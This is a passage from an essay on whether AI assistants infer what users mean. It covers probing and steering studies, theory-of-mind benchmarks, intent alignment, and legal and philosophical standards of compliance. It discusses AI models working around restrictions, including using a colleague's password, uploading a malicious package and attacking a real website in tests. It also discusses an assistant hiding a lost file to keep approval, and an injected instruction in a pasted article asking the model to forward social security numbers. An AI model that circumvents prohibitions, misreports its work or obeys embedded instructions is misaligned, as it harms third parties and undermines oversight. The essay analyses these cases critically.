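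Qwen2.5-3B's replies often didn't reflect the difference. When the sender wanted recognition, only 65% of replies respected this, and the rest offered unrequested feedback. Kwon first tried steering with an average difference, as Stolfo and colleagues had done, but this tended to produce even more feedback. Steering at a later layer, with the direction that the classifier relied on, raised the share to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect. Three raters who didn't know which replies came from steering also saw a clear improvement, though one of them was Kwon.

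Only three of the six models had much of a problem to correct.

| Model | Honours the wish for recognition by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as steering, with honouring at 0.93. But a vague suggestion to consider what the sender was looking for reduced honouring to 0.45, apparently because it prompted the model to offer help.

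Kwon concludes that models usually understand what the user means, but that some of them then fail to act on it. The results fit this unused-intention hypothesis well, but the evidence is narrow. All the models are small and open, and much weaker than the assistants people now use. One person designed the study and wrote the messages. The causal evidence comes mainly from one contrast. A second contrast, between people who want to vent and people who want a solution, gave similar results in Qwen2.5-3B, but word counts alone separated those messages fairly well. On a third contrast, between wanting support and wanting help, the probe scored 0.71 to 0.86, but steering worked no better than it did with random directions.

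When senders asked for criticism, steering towards recognition also cut the share of replies that offered any from about 0.8 to about 0.1 in two of the Qwen models. Steering made these models treat nearly everybody as wanting recognition, rather than respond more closely to what each user wanted.

### Does the probe read the wish or the reply?

More seriously, the probe may not be detecting anything about the sender. In all of Kwon's messages, whenever the sender wants recognition, a congratulatory reply is also appropriate. A state that represented "a congratulatory reply belongs here" would therefore produce the same probe results as one that represented "this person wants recognition", and no further analysis of the same messages could distinguish them. Steering doesn't distinguish them either, because strengthening either state should produce more congratulations.

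Kwon addresses a related objection, that the direction merely controls whether the model offers feedback. A direction fitted to the replies that the model gave was almost at right angles to the probe's direction, which is good evidence that the probe doesn't track which reply the model is about to give. But the reply that a message calls for can differ from the one it gets, as when a receptionist knows that a caller is due an apology but doesn't offer one. The probe may therefore still track which reply the message calls for.

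The results from base models seem to strengthen the objection. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, and "Be blunt" usually comes before criticism, so a state that registers what sort of text comes next would help the model predict it. The model might form such a state by representing what the writer wants. Kwon cites Jacob Andreas's conjecture that text predictors come to represent the agent behind the text. But the model could instead have learned which replies go with which messages.

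We can separate these possibilities with cases in which the user's state of mind and the correct action vary independently. A user who is wrong about which file is the draft could provide such cases. Suppose two people share two files, North and South. One is a draft and the other is a finished report. The conversation first establishes which file the user believes is the draft and which one really is. The user then types "Archive the draft." A rule from the office follows this message. In some cases it tells the assistant to archive the file the user has in mind, and in others the file that is now the draft.

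| The user believes the draft is | The draft is really | Action due if the rule is to go by the user | Action due if the rule is to go by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | Archive North | Archive North |
| North | South | Archive North | Archive South |
| South | North | Archive South | Archive North |
| South | South | Archive South | Archive South |

Researchers could train a probe to identify the user's belief in conversations where the rule is to act on that belief, then test it in conversations where the rule is to act on the facts. In the training conversations, the user's belief and the required action always match, as they do in Kwon's messages. If the probe detects the belief, it should still be right in all four rows. If it detects the required action, it will be right only in the first and last rows, which is no better than chance.

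Researchers could also read the activations at the end of the user's message. Because these models process text in order, those activations can't depend on a rule that comes later, so the correct action isn't yet settled. The model might still have computed an answer for each possible rule. To check, researchers could replace the activations with those from a conversation in which the user believes the opposite, and leave the facts unchanged. The model should then archive the other file if the rule is to go by the user, and the same file as before if the rule is to go by the facts. It should also change its answer about which file the user will open to check the figures. If replacing one state produced all these results, it would be hard to explain that state as being about only one reply.

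So far, such a state would represent only a belief. Testing for a wish would require conversations that also vary what the user wants. Testing for a communicative intention would require another contrast, perhaps between "Archive the draft" as a message to the assistant and the same words in a private to-do list that the assistant happens to see. The user wants the draft archived in both cases, but intends the assistant to recognise this only when sending the message.

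### Tracking what people believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with characters in stories. In a typical story, two people in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a different drink. The model must then say what one of them believes is in a particular container. If neither can see what the other does, each knows only what is in their own container.

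Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B takes several steps to work out what a person in a story believes a container holds. It gives each person, container and drink a label recording its order of appearance, and stores the labels for the person and the container together with the drink. When asked about a person and a container, the model uses their labels to look back and find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to retrieve the drink's name. If the story says that one person can see the other, a further label lets the model add what the observed person did to what the observer believes.

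The evidence comes from copying a model's activations from one story into another. In one pair, the right answer is "coffee" for the original story, where it is the second drink mentioned, and "tea" for the other story, where it is the first. When Prakash and colleagues copied late-layer activations from the other story into the original, the model answered "tea". When they copied middle-layer activations, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The middle layers must have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the reply itself, "tea". This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone would give.

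It is less clear that the model represents beliefs *as* beliefs. It keeps a record of who did what and who could see it, much like the record that Butterfill and Apperly describe in people who track beliefs without a full concept of belief. The experiments also used only stories that the model got right, and the model was asked directly about belief. Users normally give an assistant an instruction and expect it to take their beliefs into account.

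### Knowing and not using

When nobody asks about beliefs, models often fail to take them into account. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,147 everyday two-sentence stories, which language models generated and people checked. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

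| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always correctly identified Mary as unaware of the mould, yet it usually judged her as if she had known. This error resembles that of the adults who reached for a candle that the speaker couldn't see. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) reports that most leading models from January 2026 also had trouble, performing close to chance at predicting people's actions from what those people knew, and at noticing when a character acted on knowledge that they couldn't have had.

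Models did better when their own answer about what the character knew was put back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then predicted behaviour correctly 96.9% of the time, and the accuracy of its judgements rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o also improved, but its judgement accuracy reached only 42.2%. Asking the models to think step by step generally helped less, because they could reason at length without considering what the character knew. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned carefully about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, even though the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

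*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three explanations of such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or it may form the right representation without connecting it to its choice of action. The effect of the reminder counts against a simple lack of ability but doesn't decide between the other two explanations. Only the last supports the unused-intention hypothesis, because if GPT-5 doesn't work out what Mary knows until somebody asks, it has no representation to ignore. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests intervening on a model's representations of beliefs while it plays a game such as Hanabi, in which players have to consider what their partners know without being asked about it.

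The idea of an unused representation is also problematic, because a probe can find information in a model that the model never uses, just as a doctor can learn somebody's age from an X-ray. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers the objection that a probe may capture only part of what governs a model's actions, and answers that the same gap appears when the model states its estimate in words. This is a good answer for games in which the model states its beliefs, but in Kwon's experiments the model never states the senders' wishes, so we have to rely on steering. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state represents something only if training selected it for carrying that information. The state must therefore have been useful on some occasions, so the unused-intention hypothesis makes sense only if models sometimes act on the representation.

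Most of these studies of model internals examine models that reply immediately, whereas many current assistants reason in writing first. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which tests whether models act correctly on what a teammate knows, notes that models allowed to reason in writing often copy out parts of the scenario and so prompt themselves to the right answer. Such a model could represent what a user believes in a sentence of its written reasoning, and a probe of its activations before it starts writing might miss this.

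### Hints and mistaken users

Tests with recent models come closer to real instructions. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave email assistants the same tasks in different words. Another model rewrote each direct request as a hint, a stated need or an observation, and a series of checks was meant to ensure that the task stayed the same. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 52.7% of the time with the original wording, and indirect wording lowered that rate by 22.4 percentage points. On an easier set, the rate fell by 10.7 points from 90.7%. The two other models tested on the harder set, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6, also did worse with hints. The assistants failed mostly by leaving out required actions, and they did not take significantly more wrong ones.

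A model that reliably represented what its user wanted and acted on it shouldn't be this sensitive to wording. The results for *formal* requests, which lowered GPT-5.6-terra's score by 13.9 and 12.2 points, further support the mapping hypothesis. A formal request usually states plainly what the user wants, but it often puts the important verb in a subordinate clause. On the easier tasks, formal wording raised the proportion of cases in which the assistant did nothing from 0.4% to 12.2%. It is hard to see why a model that was inferring intentions would do so much worse at inferring them from formal English.

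But a crude mapping from wording to action doesn't fit the results well either, since GPT-5.6-terra still completed most of the easier tasks when given only a hint. The omissions could also mean that the model recognised the request but didn't act on it. Asking it in a separate conversation what each user wanted would help to check this. Giving the same hints to people would also help, since they too might treat some of them as mere remarks.

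*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the closest existing work to the experiment with the two files, studies requests that rest on users' mistakes. In its example, a program stops with an error because it can't find a package. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks the assistant to install it again. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it won't help. Ruan and colleagues also analysed real conversations with coding assistants and found that about 47% of instructions were incomplete or wrong in some way. The assistants noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of these cases.

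An assistant that installs the package again has understood the instruction and complied with it, so this is not necessarily a failure of comprehension. The assistant has missed a mistaken belief behind the instruction, and so the user's further goal of getting the program to run.

Ruan and colleagues then built 390 test cases about software, teaching, cultural knowledge and personal preferences. In one condition, they asked models only to help the user. In another, they told models to first work out the user's beliefs and background, then use them in the solution. The table gives the solutions' average scores out of 100.

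| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the user's beliefs first | The same, after ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |

Telling the models to infer beliefs usually helped, although Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on preferences. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it helped much more than telling the model to think step by step, which gave 26. Supplying the user's actual beliefs generally improved the solutions, and supplying another user's made them worse. Ruan and colleagues conclude that models don't reliably use their ability to infer mental states unless told to.

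The result fits that conclusion, but the instruction to infer the user's beliefs also hints that the user may be wrong, so a model might do better only because it has started to doubt the request. Similarly, "the user believes that the package is missing" is a clue that the package may be there, and a false clue about another user's problem would naturally hurt performance. A better comparison would be to have the model check whether the request is based on a mistake about the task, without mentioning the user's mind. If that helped as much, the models would have gained from thinking about the package, and their score would be little evidence that they had thought about the user.

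## What intent alignment can rest on without intention recovery

An assistant that reinstalls a package that was already there has followed the user's instruction, but the program is still broken. People who work on AI alignment would mostly want to know whether the assistant was trying to do what the user wanted. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He repeated the definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he called the property *intent alignment*.

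The "intent" in "intent alignment" is what the operator wants the system to do, which is different from a communicative intention. Our user wants the drafts to stay readable in the archive and would be annoyed to find them encrypted, but has never thought of saying so. A fraudster could recognise what the user means by "Archive the old drafts", and that the user intends this recognition, while planning to steal the budget. The fraudster would then have recovered the communicative intention without being aligned with the user.

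What the user wants *the assistant* to do is also narrower than the user's further goals. You may want somebody to look after your parents without wanting your employee to do it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest how to approach the colleague, but it must not message them on its own initiative.

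Christiano adds that an aligned system can be wrong about what its operator wants. A system that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is still trying to do whatever the operator wants. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of the definition, and it is the one Christiano intends. On the *de re* reading, the system is trying to do the particular thing the operator wants, for whatever reason. An assistant who archives the right drafts just to impress the manager satisfies only the *de re* reading.

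### From missing intentions to missing motives

If language models follow instructions without recovering communicative intentions, one might worry that they can't be intent aligned. The worry depends on this argument:

1. The assistant follows instructions without recovering its users' communicative intentions.
2. If it doesn't recover their communicative intentions, it doesn't represent what they want.
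3. A system that doesn't represent what somebody wants can't be trying to do what that person wants.
4. So the assistant isn't trying to do what its users want.

Premise (2) is false. Parents try to give a newborn what it wants, although a newborn can hardly intend them to recognise its intentions. They go by when it last fed and what stopped the crying yesterday. Similarly, an assistant can learn what the user wants from the calendar, the state of the files and earlier complaints. It can also treat the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, much as a doctor treats a cough as evidence of illness, without considering what the user intended it to recognise.

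The argument is stronger if its first step instead supposes that the assistant represents *nothing* about what its users want. That would be true of the receiver in Skyrms's urn model, and of a language model that only maps wordings to responses. The conclusion then depends on premise (3). The premise is false on the *de re* reading, because an assistant could be trying to get the drafts into the archive, which is in fact what the user wants, without representing anybody's wants. But it looks correct on the *de dicto* reading. An assistant that can't register what the user wants can't be aiming at it, and will keep following the user's words when they don't match what the user wants.

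The representation can be crude. Suppose the assistant keeps a score for each kind of outcome, raises the score when the user seems pleased and lowers it when the user complains, and chooses actions whose likely outcomes have high scores. It has no concept of wanting, but if the user starts to prefer archives sorted by date, the scores will change and the assistant will start sorting by date, even in folders nobody has complained about. This seems enough to count as trying, in the sense that a dog tries to please its owner.

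It is also risky, because an assistant that tracks whether the user is pleased may be trying only to please. We could test this by giving it a chance to get approval without doing the work. For example, if it has lost one of the drafts, we could see whether it reports the loss or changes the list so that nobody will notice. An assistant that hides the loss has represented the user's reactions well but was never trying to do what the user wanted.

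Critics of Christiano's definition have asked how to distinguish a system that is wrong about what its operator wants from one that is pursuing something else. Suppose an assistant infers, from the files a user opens most often, that the user wants all the others deleted, and starts deleting them. Whether it is trying to do what the user wants should depend partly on how it responds to contrary evidence. If it stops when the user reacts with alarm, it was mistaken about the user's wishes. It is hard to see how fulfilling those wishes could be its aim if no evidence would make it stop.

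So intent alignment doesn't require an assistant to recover communicative intentions, but it does require some sensitivity to what people want beyond the literal meaning of their words. That sensitivity isn't enough, since Kwon's models apparently detected what senders wanted but often didn't act on it.

Christiano admits that his definition is imprecise, and thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying". Suppose again that the user types "Archive all the old drafts", having forgotten that the chair plans to show one of them. The assistant archives all twelve, and the user says, "That's not what I meant." Even an assistant with excellent motives needs some standard for what counts as following the instruction to tell whether this complaint is fair.

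### What a reasonable reader would do

One standard is what a reasonable reader would take the words to require in the circumstances. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, proposed this standard for legal documents in *The Theory of Legal Interpretation* (1899). He thought courts should ask what the words would mean "in the mouth of a normal speaker of English", not what their author meant.

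Lawyers who read statutes in this way are called *textualists*, and they needn't be literal-minded. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a man who had tried to trade a gun for cocaine had "used" a firearm in a drug crime. Antonin Scalia, the best-known textualist on the court, disagreed. He pointed out that somebody who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether your grandfather's walking stick is on display in your hall.

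By this standard the assistant complied, since the user wrote "all" and stated no exception. If the user objects, "That's not what I meant," the reply is that the user should have written something else. Other competent readers can settle the dispute without asking the user. The assistant could have got it wrong, for example by archiving only files with "old" in their names, and the user can also be wrong about what the message required.

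This is rather harsh on someone asking for help. Most readers of a statute don't work for the legislature and can't ask it what it meant. An assistant is more like an agent acting for a client, and the law expects more of agents than of people reading a statute. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the client wants, based on what the client has said and done and what the agent knows of the client's objectives. So if the assistant had seen the agenda for the meeting, it would probably have been unreasonable to archive the chair's draft without saying anything. But an agent isn't held to a wish that the client has given no sign of.

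Agency law also covers requests with two reasonable readings. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a buyer in Liverpool had asked a firm in Mauritius to buy 500 tons of sugar, give or take 50 if that helped in finding a suitable ship. The firm shipped about 400 tons, planning to send the rest separately, and the buyer refused it because he had wanted a single cargo. The House of Lords decided for the firm because it had honestly acted on one possible reading of an unclear letter. In 1983 another English judge, Robert Goff, qualified this by saying that an agent with modern means of communication may have to ask if the ambiguity is obvious and there is time. A program already in conversation with its user can easily ask.

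In its 2025 text, OpenAI applied the idea of reasonableness to the speaker instead of the reader. The model was to assume that a user had the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person unless there was evidence to the contrary. An assistant can fill many gaps this way without knowing anything about the individual. But it will keep going wrong with unusual users until they complain, because it makes the same assumption about everyone.

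### What requests like this are for

On Millikan's account, a form of words has the function that explains why people keep using it, so one could judge compliance by whether the assistant's action performed that function. This can work better than going by dictionary meanings. In an example from OpenAI, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The desktop is then clean in the dictionary sense, but the assistant hasn't performed the function of the request. People have kept asking for things to be cleaned up because they usually got them back tidier, with the contents intact.

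The evidence in a dispute is the history of such requests, and nobody involved has special authority about it. Mistakes are possible because things can fail to perform their functions. But when the user says "That's not what I meant", two things are true on Millikan's account. The words did what they were for, and the user's own purpose, which may have been to get the office ready for the meeting, failed. The theory of functions doesn't determine whether the assistant should be held responsible for the user's purpose as well as the words.

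If training rewarded a language model's responses for winning approval, then winning approval may be their function. We should still be able to call such a response wrong, so the standard has to come from what *users* have used these requests for.

### What people would correct

Wittgenstein's remarks suggest that the assistant complied if people who share the practice would accept what it did, and made a mistake if they would correct it. The user can say "That's not what I meant" to correct the assistant and tell it how to go on, without describing anything that was in their mind when they typed the instruction. Next time, the assistant will look at the agenda before it touches any drafts.

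The people who take part in the practice settle the dispute, and the user is only one of them. A colleague who reads the message may say, "But you told it to archive all of them." If the only test were whether the user accepts the result, an assistant that was good at persuading the user to accept things could never be wrong.

Corrections also have to come in time. The chair's draft is easy to move back, so the office can let a newcomer learn about archiving by making mistakes, but it couldn't teach anybody to delete files that way unless it had backups. In one OpenAI example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the model to suggest showing a list first, and archiving the emails instead of deleting them. More generally, it tells models to make a backup or do a trial run before doing anything irreversible,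 and to explain how to reverse what they have done. These measures reduce the harm from a wrong guess about what the user meant, without requiring a better guess.

### Reading the words and estimating the goal

An assistant can also work out what the words require, as a competent speaker of English would, and separately estimate what the user is trying to achieve. If one action satisfies both, it goes ahead. An assistant that knows about the agenda will find that the two conflict over the chair's draft, so it can archive the other eleven and ask about that one.

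Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes. Christiano says that an aligned system would consider how much the decision matters to the operator, how sure it is already, and how annoying the question would be. In a simple version, let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the time the user would lose if it is, and *q* the time it takes to answer a question. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

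*pL* > *q*.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the chair still needs the draft, and answering the assistant's question would take half a minute. Getting a draft back from the archive takes two minutes, so the expected loss from archiving it is 0.2 minutes. That is less than the time it takes to answer, so the assistant shouldn't ask. If the instruction were to delete the drafts, and rewriting one would take three hours, the expected loss would be 18 minutes and the assistant should ask. People also dislike unpleasant surprises more than this calculation allows for, which is a reason to ask somewhat more often.

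This standard requires mindreading, because the assistant has to represent the user's goals and sometimes the user's beliefs, but it doesn't require the assistant to recover the reflexive intention that Grice described. In a dispute, speakers of English decide what the words mean, and the user has the main say about the goals. The assistant can therefore misunderstand either the words or the goals, and it can ask which mistake the user is complaining about. "You said all of them, but I didn't know that the chair needed one" is a better answer to "That's not what I meant" than an apology or a defence.

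An assistant that is confident in its estimate of the user's goal may start to treat the user's words as a rough hint. OpenAI's 2025 rules guard against this by requiring an agreed scope for any long task, which covers what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must check with the user. The model must stay within that scope, and if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, the model can only propose a wider one.

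### What the assistant's job requires

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with the normative standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with anybody's preferences. They want the people affected to negotiate these standards.

On this view, the assistant made a mistake if a competent person in its job would have acted differently. If preparing for meetings is part of the job, it should have checked the agenda, and the user's complaint is fair even though the message said "all". The complaint is unfair if the assistant only looks after the file server. An assistant that deletes records the office has a legal duty to keep has done its job badly, even if the user clearly asked for it and is delighted with the result. Whoever has authority over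 the role, such as an employer, a professional body or a court, settles the dispute.

Much of an assistant's job is to do what people want, and to that extent the norms of its role depend on the preferences they were supposed to replace. But the role also determines whose wants count, how much initiative the assistant should take, and what it should refuse, and no amount of information about the user would settle those things.

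The source of the norms is less clear. Lawyers and archivists have worked out theirs over a long time, but general-purpose AI assistants have existed for only a few years, and developers have written most of the rules for them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes itself as writing the rules and setting the boundaries, within which other developers direct applications and users direct the model's work. This is quite different from the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

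The five standards also disagree about two other complaints. In one, there were two folders of old drafts, nothing indicated which one the user had in mind, and the assistant picked the wrong one without asking. In the other, the user thought "archive" meant "delete" and was surprised to find the drafts still existed.

| Standard | The assistant picked the wrong folder | The user thought "archive" meant "delete" |
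|---|---|---|
| Reasonable reader | An honest reading of an unclear request, but it should have asked | The assistant complied |
| Function of the request | The words did their work on some old drafts; the user's purpose failed | The words did their work; the user's purpose failed |
| Correction within a practice | The user corrects the assistant | Colleagues correct the user |
| Words plus estimated goal | Either folder fits the words; the assistant was wrong about the goal, or should have seen that it didn't know | The assistant complied, and had no reason to suspect a different goal |
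| Norms of the role | A competent assistant would have asked | The assistant did its job, and should confirm before deleting anything now |

### "That's not what I meant"

An intentionalist will point out that in both of these cases, and with the chair's draft, the user complains about what they *meant*. If that complaint can show that the assistant got it wrong, then the real standard is what the user intended, and the other standards are only ways of guessing at it.

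The complaint "That's not what I meant" doesn't always concern a communicative intention. A user who says "I meant the other folder" is reporting one. But the user who forgot about the chair's draft did mean all of them, and later found that this didn't serve their purpose. People also make the complaint when they have changed their minds, sometimes without realising they have. An assistant that took every such remark as a report of an earlier intention would often be wrong.

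The case of the wrong folder is the intentionalist's best one, because both the user and the assistant will agree, rightly, that what the user had in mind settles which folder was meant. But intention can settle such disputes without being what a hearer normally computes. Similarly, people keep appointments by the clock on the wall. If two clocks disagree, we use official time to decide which is wrong, and official time depends on atomic clocks that hardly anyone has consulted. People can still arrive punctually without consulting an atomic clock or working out what one would show.

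Wall clocks are useful only because people set them from time to time, directly or indirectly, by the official time. Similarly, an assistant can rely on words, routines and prominent folders only if these usually lead to what users intend and somebody corrects the assistant when they don't. Training can provide some of that correction in advance. The rest has to come from users, who must be able to notice a mistake and object to it before it is too late.

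Sometimes the user can't correct a misunderstanding. The user may never look in the archive, the assistant may have sent the drafts to a client, or the person who gave the instruction may have died. In such cases the assistant has to do more of the work beforehand, including the mindreading it could otherwise skip. How much an assistant needs to know about a user's mind therefore depends partly on how easily the user can undo what it does.

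Even when a user appeals to what they meant, the appeal relies on public evidence. If the user claims to have meant the other folder but had been talking about the budget all morning, colleagues may doubt the claim. The same is true in agency law of clients who later announce wishes they never expressed. The user may be right about what they intended and still have no fair complaint against the assistant.

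### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build assistants mostly publish rules that combine the user's words with an estimate of the user's goals. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should consider the literal wording together with the underlying intent and the context. If the intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. Some of the examples contain no instruction. A user who only pastes in an error message is probably hoping for an explanation, and one who pastes in code and a list of failed tests probably wants a fix. Because most people who paste in an error message want it explained, a model could respond correctly without considering whether this user meant it to recognise anything, though a Gricean could treat both examples as hints.

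In another example, the user asks for help with an email about a productivity article and pastes in the article. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The line is in the user's own message, and its meaning is clear. The model should draft the email and ask whether the user wants the search and forwarding done. The right response depends on whether the user intended the model to act on that line, which is close to Grice's question. But the model can raise that question just by noticing that the line looks like part of the article and has nothing to do with the task.

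OpenAI revised its rules in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment where the instructions run out. Newsroom America quotes OpenAI as describing faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". This is intent in Christiano's sense, but it is broader than his definition, since many things matter to people that they don't want an assistant to pursue.

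The revised rules address the danger in that breadth. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them as criticising a model that follows instructions only literally or tries to win immediate approval, and equally one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email they may later regret, the model can raise this, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In our example, the assistant should tell the user about the chair's draft and then do as they say, even if it expects them to regret it.

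Mowshowitz approves of the discussion of letter and spirit but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. That criticism matters particularly for unclear requests, because everybody agrees that an assistant should be neither too literal nor too presumptuous, but people disagree about how to apply that to a particular draft.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a similar standard. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", attend to the goals behind them, and ask when something is really ambiguous. The constitution also draws on the norms of a role by suggesting that Claude consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its models to fail a task that conflicts with a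 rule rather than work around the rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

### Working around a restriction

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This raises the question of whether Claude failed to understand the restriction or understood it and carried on anyway.

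Working around a restriction doesn't prove that an assistant understands it. Suppose our assistant tries to save the drafts in the archive folder, is refused access, and gets them in by using a colleague's password. It may have treated the refusal as a technical fault, like a jammed drawer, and looked for another way. Someone who understands a refusal as a *prohibition* knows that it applies to the other ways in as well. An assistant that misses this has failed to comprehend the restriction, even if it registered that one route was closed. If instead it knows that it isn't supposed to put anything in the folder and does so because the user wants the job finished, its comprehension is fine and the fault lies in what it is trying to do.

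An earlier group of incidents shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Anthropic was testing models on exercises that required them to attack computer systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

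The models seem to have understood their instructions but been wrong about the facts because somebody had misinformed them, and Christiano's definition allows for such mistakes. Anthropic also found that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop the task. But a model that is merely mistaken should stop once it learns the truth. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still took offensive actions.

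That suggests the problem is motivation, at least for Mythos 5. The model had the relevant information, but it didn't affect the model's behavior enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because thinking harm is more likely isn't the same as being sure of it, and a model may reasonably give some weight to an explicit statement that it is in a simulation. A better test would vary how certain the model is of harm and check whether it stops at any level of certainty. Researchers could also ask it, in a separate conversation, what the people running the exercise would want it to do. If it answers correctly and attacks anyway, better comprehension won't solve the problem.

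The developers' rules about restrictions seem designed to address both kinds of failure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now tells its models not to get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. Anthropic's constitution says that it is fine for Claude to report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and that doing so is much better than subverting a safeguard. A model can follow these rules without inferring why a restriction exists or how the person who imposed it would feel about a clever exception.

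It doesn't have to rely on its user's reaction either. When the assistant uses a colleague's password to get the drafts into the archive, the user may be happy, since the drafts are where they should be and the meeting goes well. The complaint will come from the colleague or the administrator who locked the folder, neither of whom was part of the conversation.
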